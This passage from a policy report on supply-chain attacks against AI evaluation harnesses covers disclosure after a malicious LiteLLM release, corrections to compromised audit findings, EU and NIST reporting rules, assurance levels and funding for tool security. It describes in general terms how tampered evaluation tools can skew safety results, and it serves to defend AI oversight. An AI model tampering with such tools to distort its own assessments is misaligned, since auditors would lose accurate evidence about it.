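### Telling people and correcting the report

The group should tell the developer as soon as it confirms the infection, because the stolen keys may give access to the unreleased model. It should also alert other evaluators who use the same tools, and the library's maintainers and PyPI if they don't already know. A confidentiality agreement might prevent the group from naming the model, but these others need only the package's name, version and hash, and the dates. It is easiest to agree on what the group may share before the audit starts, in the contract.

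Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. Auditors would benefit from joining too, since an attack on a shared harness could affect several audits at once.

The group then has to correct its published findings. SecureBio promises to publish errata when it finds errors or changes its opinion. A useful correction would name the affected evaluations and the malicious version, give the old and new figures, and say whether the conclusion has changed. In the invented case, one compliance rate rises from 2% to 8%, which is above the 5% limit used in earlier examples, so the group would have to withdraw its finding that the model passed. It should also say that one affected result held up, because readers who know about the attack will wonder about it.

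Developers will want to see a correction before the auditor publishes it. SecureBio already lets developers check its reports for confidential business information but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings, and the same rule would work for corrections.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that every finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Their examples are the model version, its safety configuration and how the developer deploys it. Auditors could add the integrity of their own tools to these conditions, so that news of a compromise would suspend the affected results until someone had checked them.

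### What the rules ask of auditors

The current rules and guidance discussed here contain no clear instruction for auditors to verify that their own software is genuine. One proposal covers attacks on verification tools, but only for a kind of audit that nobody can yet carry out.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice is for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission released the code on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it must bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Those evaluators need relevant expertise, "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and an agreement to protect confidential information. Checking the origin of a harness could count as such a protocol, but the text doesn't mention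 it.

Two other parts of the code are slightly more relevant. One requires developers to give evaluation teams engineering support, including help finding software bugs that might make a model look less capable than it is. The other requires a security review of any software interface with access to an unreleased model's weights, which would presumably include an auditor's interpretability library.

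If a compromised tool makes a risk assessment materially inaccurate, the developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office. The EU's code of practice allows a "reasonable amount of time" for this, then five business days to share the confirmed update. If a developer's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, the developer must file a first report within five days of learning of that involvement. A stolen API key probably wouldn't qualify on its own. Because these duties fall on the developer, the audit contract should set a deadline for the auditors to report a compromise.

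The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

Manufacturers must now report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents, which TechTarget says include the introduction of malicious code into a product. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month of that notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw.

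The October attack on LiteLLM came about six weeks after these rules took effect. If the company counts as a manufacturer in the EU market, it had until about 13:00 UTC on October 22 to send its first warning to the authorities. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, but a project may not know who has downloaded its free package.

The Act treats some open-source organisations, called stewards, more lightly. The European Union defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy. According to ENISA, they must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.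 Stewards don't face administrative fines, according to Bright Defense's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 2026 Reporting Deadline*, and small companies get some relief if they miss the 24-hour deadline.

An individual volunteer can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons. A non-profit such as EleutherAI might be one. An evaluator that only uses someone else's harness isn't supplying a product, so the Act doesn't require it to report anything.

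In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, a voluntary secure development profile for organisations that produce AI models, build systems from them or acquire those systems. It extends NIST's general advice on secure software, which includes protecting development tools and checking third-party components. Evaluators could apply that advice to a harness, but NIST didn't write the profile for auditors.

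A newer draft does address evaluation, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on it until March 31. The International Network's guidance builds on this draft and asks evaluators to compare an AI judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. This comparison tests one tool, the judge, and could expose tampering with it. The guidance also recommends frameworks such as Inspect because they reduce the risk of coding errors, but it doesn't explain how to check that an installed copy is genuine.

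SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum have adopted a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio says its practice under the standard is for evaluators to disclose which frameworks, tools and settings they used. Such disclosure would help readers identify reports that an attack might have affected, especially if it included exact versions.

Brundage and colleagues' proposal, from the AI auditing research institute AVERI, describes four levels of assurance. At the first two, auditors rely partly on the developer's statements or on samples of its work. At the third, they have full access to its models for years, but they still assume that their monitoring works, and they remain uncertain about unknown problems in open-source code. The fourth level is the only one at which testers attack the verification tools themselves and several audit teams work with no shared dependencies. Brundage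 and colleagues consider this level infeasible today but think it might be ready in late 2027 if investment starts soon.

A well-funded attacker would probably be more interested in audits at the higher levels, because more depends on the result. But simple checks, such as comparing hashes, work at the first level and take little effort, so there is no good reason to wait until the fourth level to use them.

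### Who should pay for safer tools

Strict requirements would burden small evaluators most, because verifying a harness costs about the same however many audits use it. If verification costs $60,000 a year, it adds 20% to the costs of a group that does one $300,000 audit a year, but 2% to the costs of a group that does ten.

Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, and they worry that fear of lawsuits may already lead smaller auditors to refuse work on the riskiest systems. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices. If those practices included expensive tool checks, the smallest auditors might have trouble qualifying for the protection.

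A very demanding standard could also leave some models with no outside testing. Under the EU code, a developer that searches for qualified outside evaluators and can't find any, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, may continue without them, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

Strict rules could also drive away volunteers who maintain useful packages. The Cyber Resilience Act largely avoids this by putting its heaviest duties on manufacturers. But Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before.

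Voluntary effort has not protected shared tools well. LiteLLM has a company behind it and many large users, yet attackers published malicious versions twice in seven months. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives alone are unlikely to pay for the work needed to keep AI systems free of tampering. Their argument is about models, but it probably applies even more to a free evaluation harness, since any company that pays to secure it also helps competitors who pay nothing.

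Sharing the expensive checks would settle much of this disagreement. If a government institute verified and signed each major release of Inspect, small groups would only have to confirm that their copy matched. Every auditor can afford to record package hashes and keep logs on a separate machine, and these measures saved most of the work in the invented case. Regulators could reasonably require both of everyone and leave full verification to organisations with the money for it.

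Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who didn't meet the standards. It would also be a sensible body to check shared software, though they don't propose this.

Several organizations currently pay for these tools and their security. The British government funds AISI's work on Inspect. LiteLLM's company is responsible for its own security, and after the March attack it hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate how it built and published its packages. Nearly all these tools depend on PyPI, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that Microsoft and Google helped to start, funds two security posts at the foundation that runs PyPI, and the foundation asks companies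 that use Python to donate.

Brundage and colleagues call on philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research on verification, including independent teams that try to fool it. That money would go mainly to new technology. The harnesses that auditors already use also need people to review contributions, replace old credentials and answer security reports. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost of this work.
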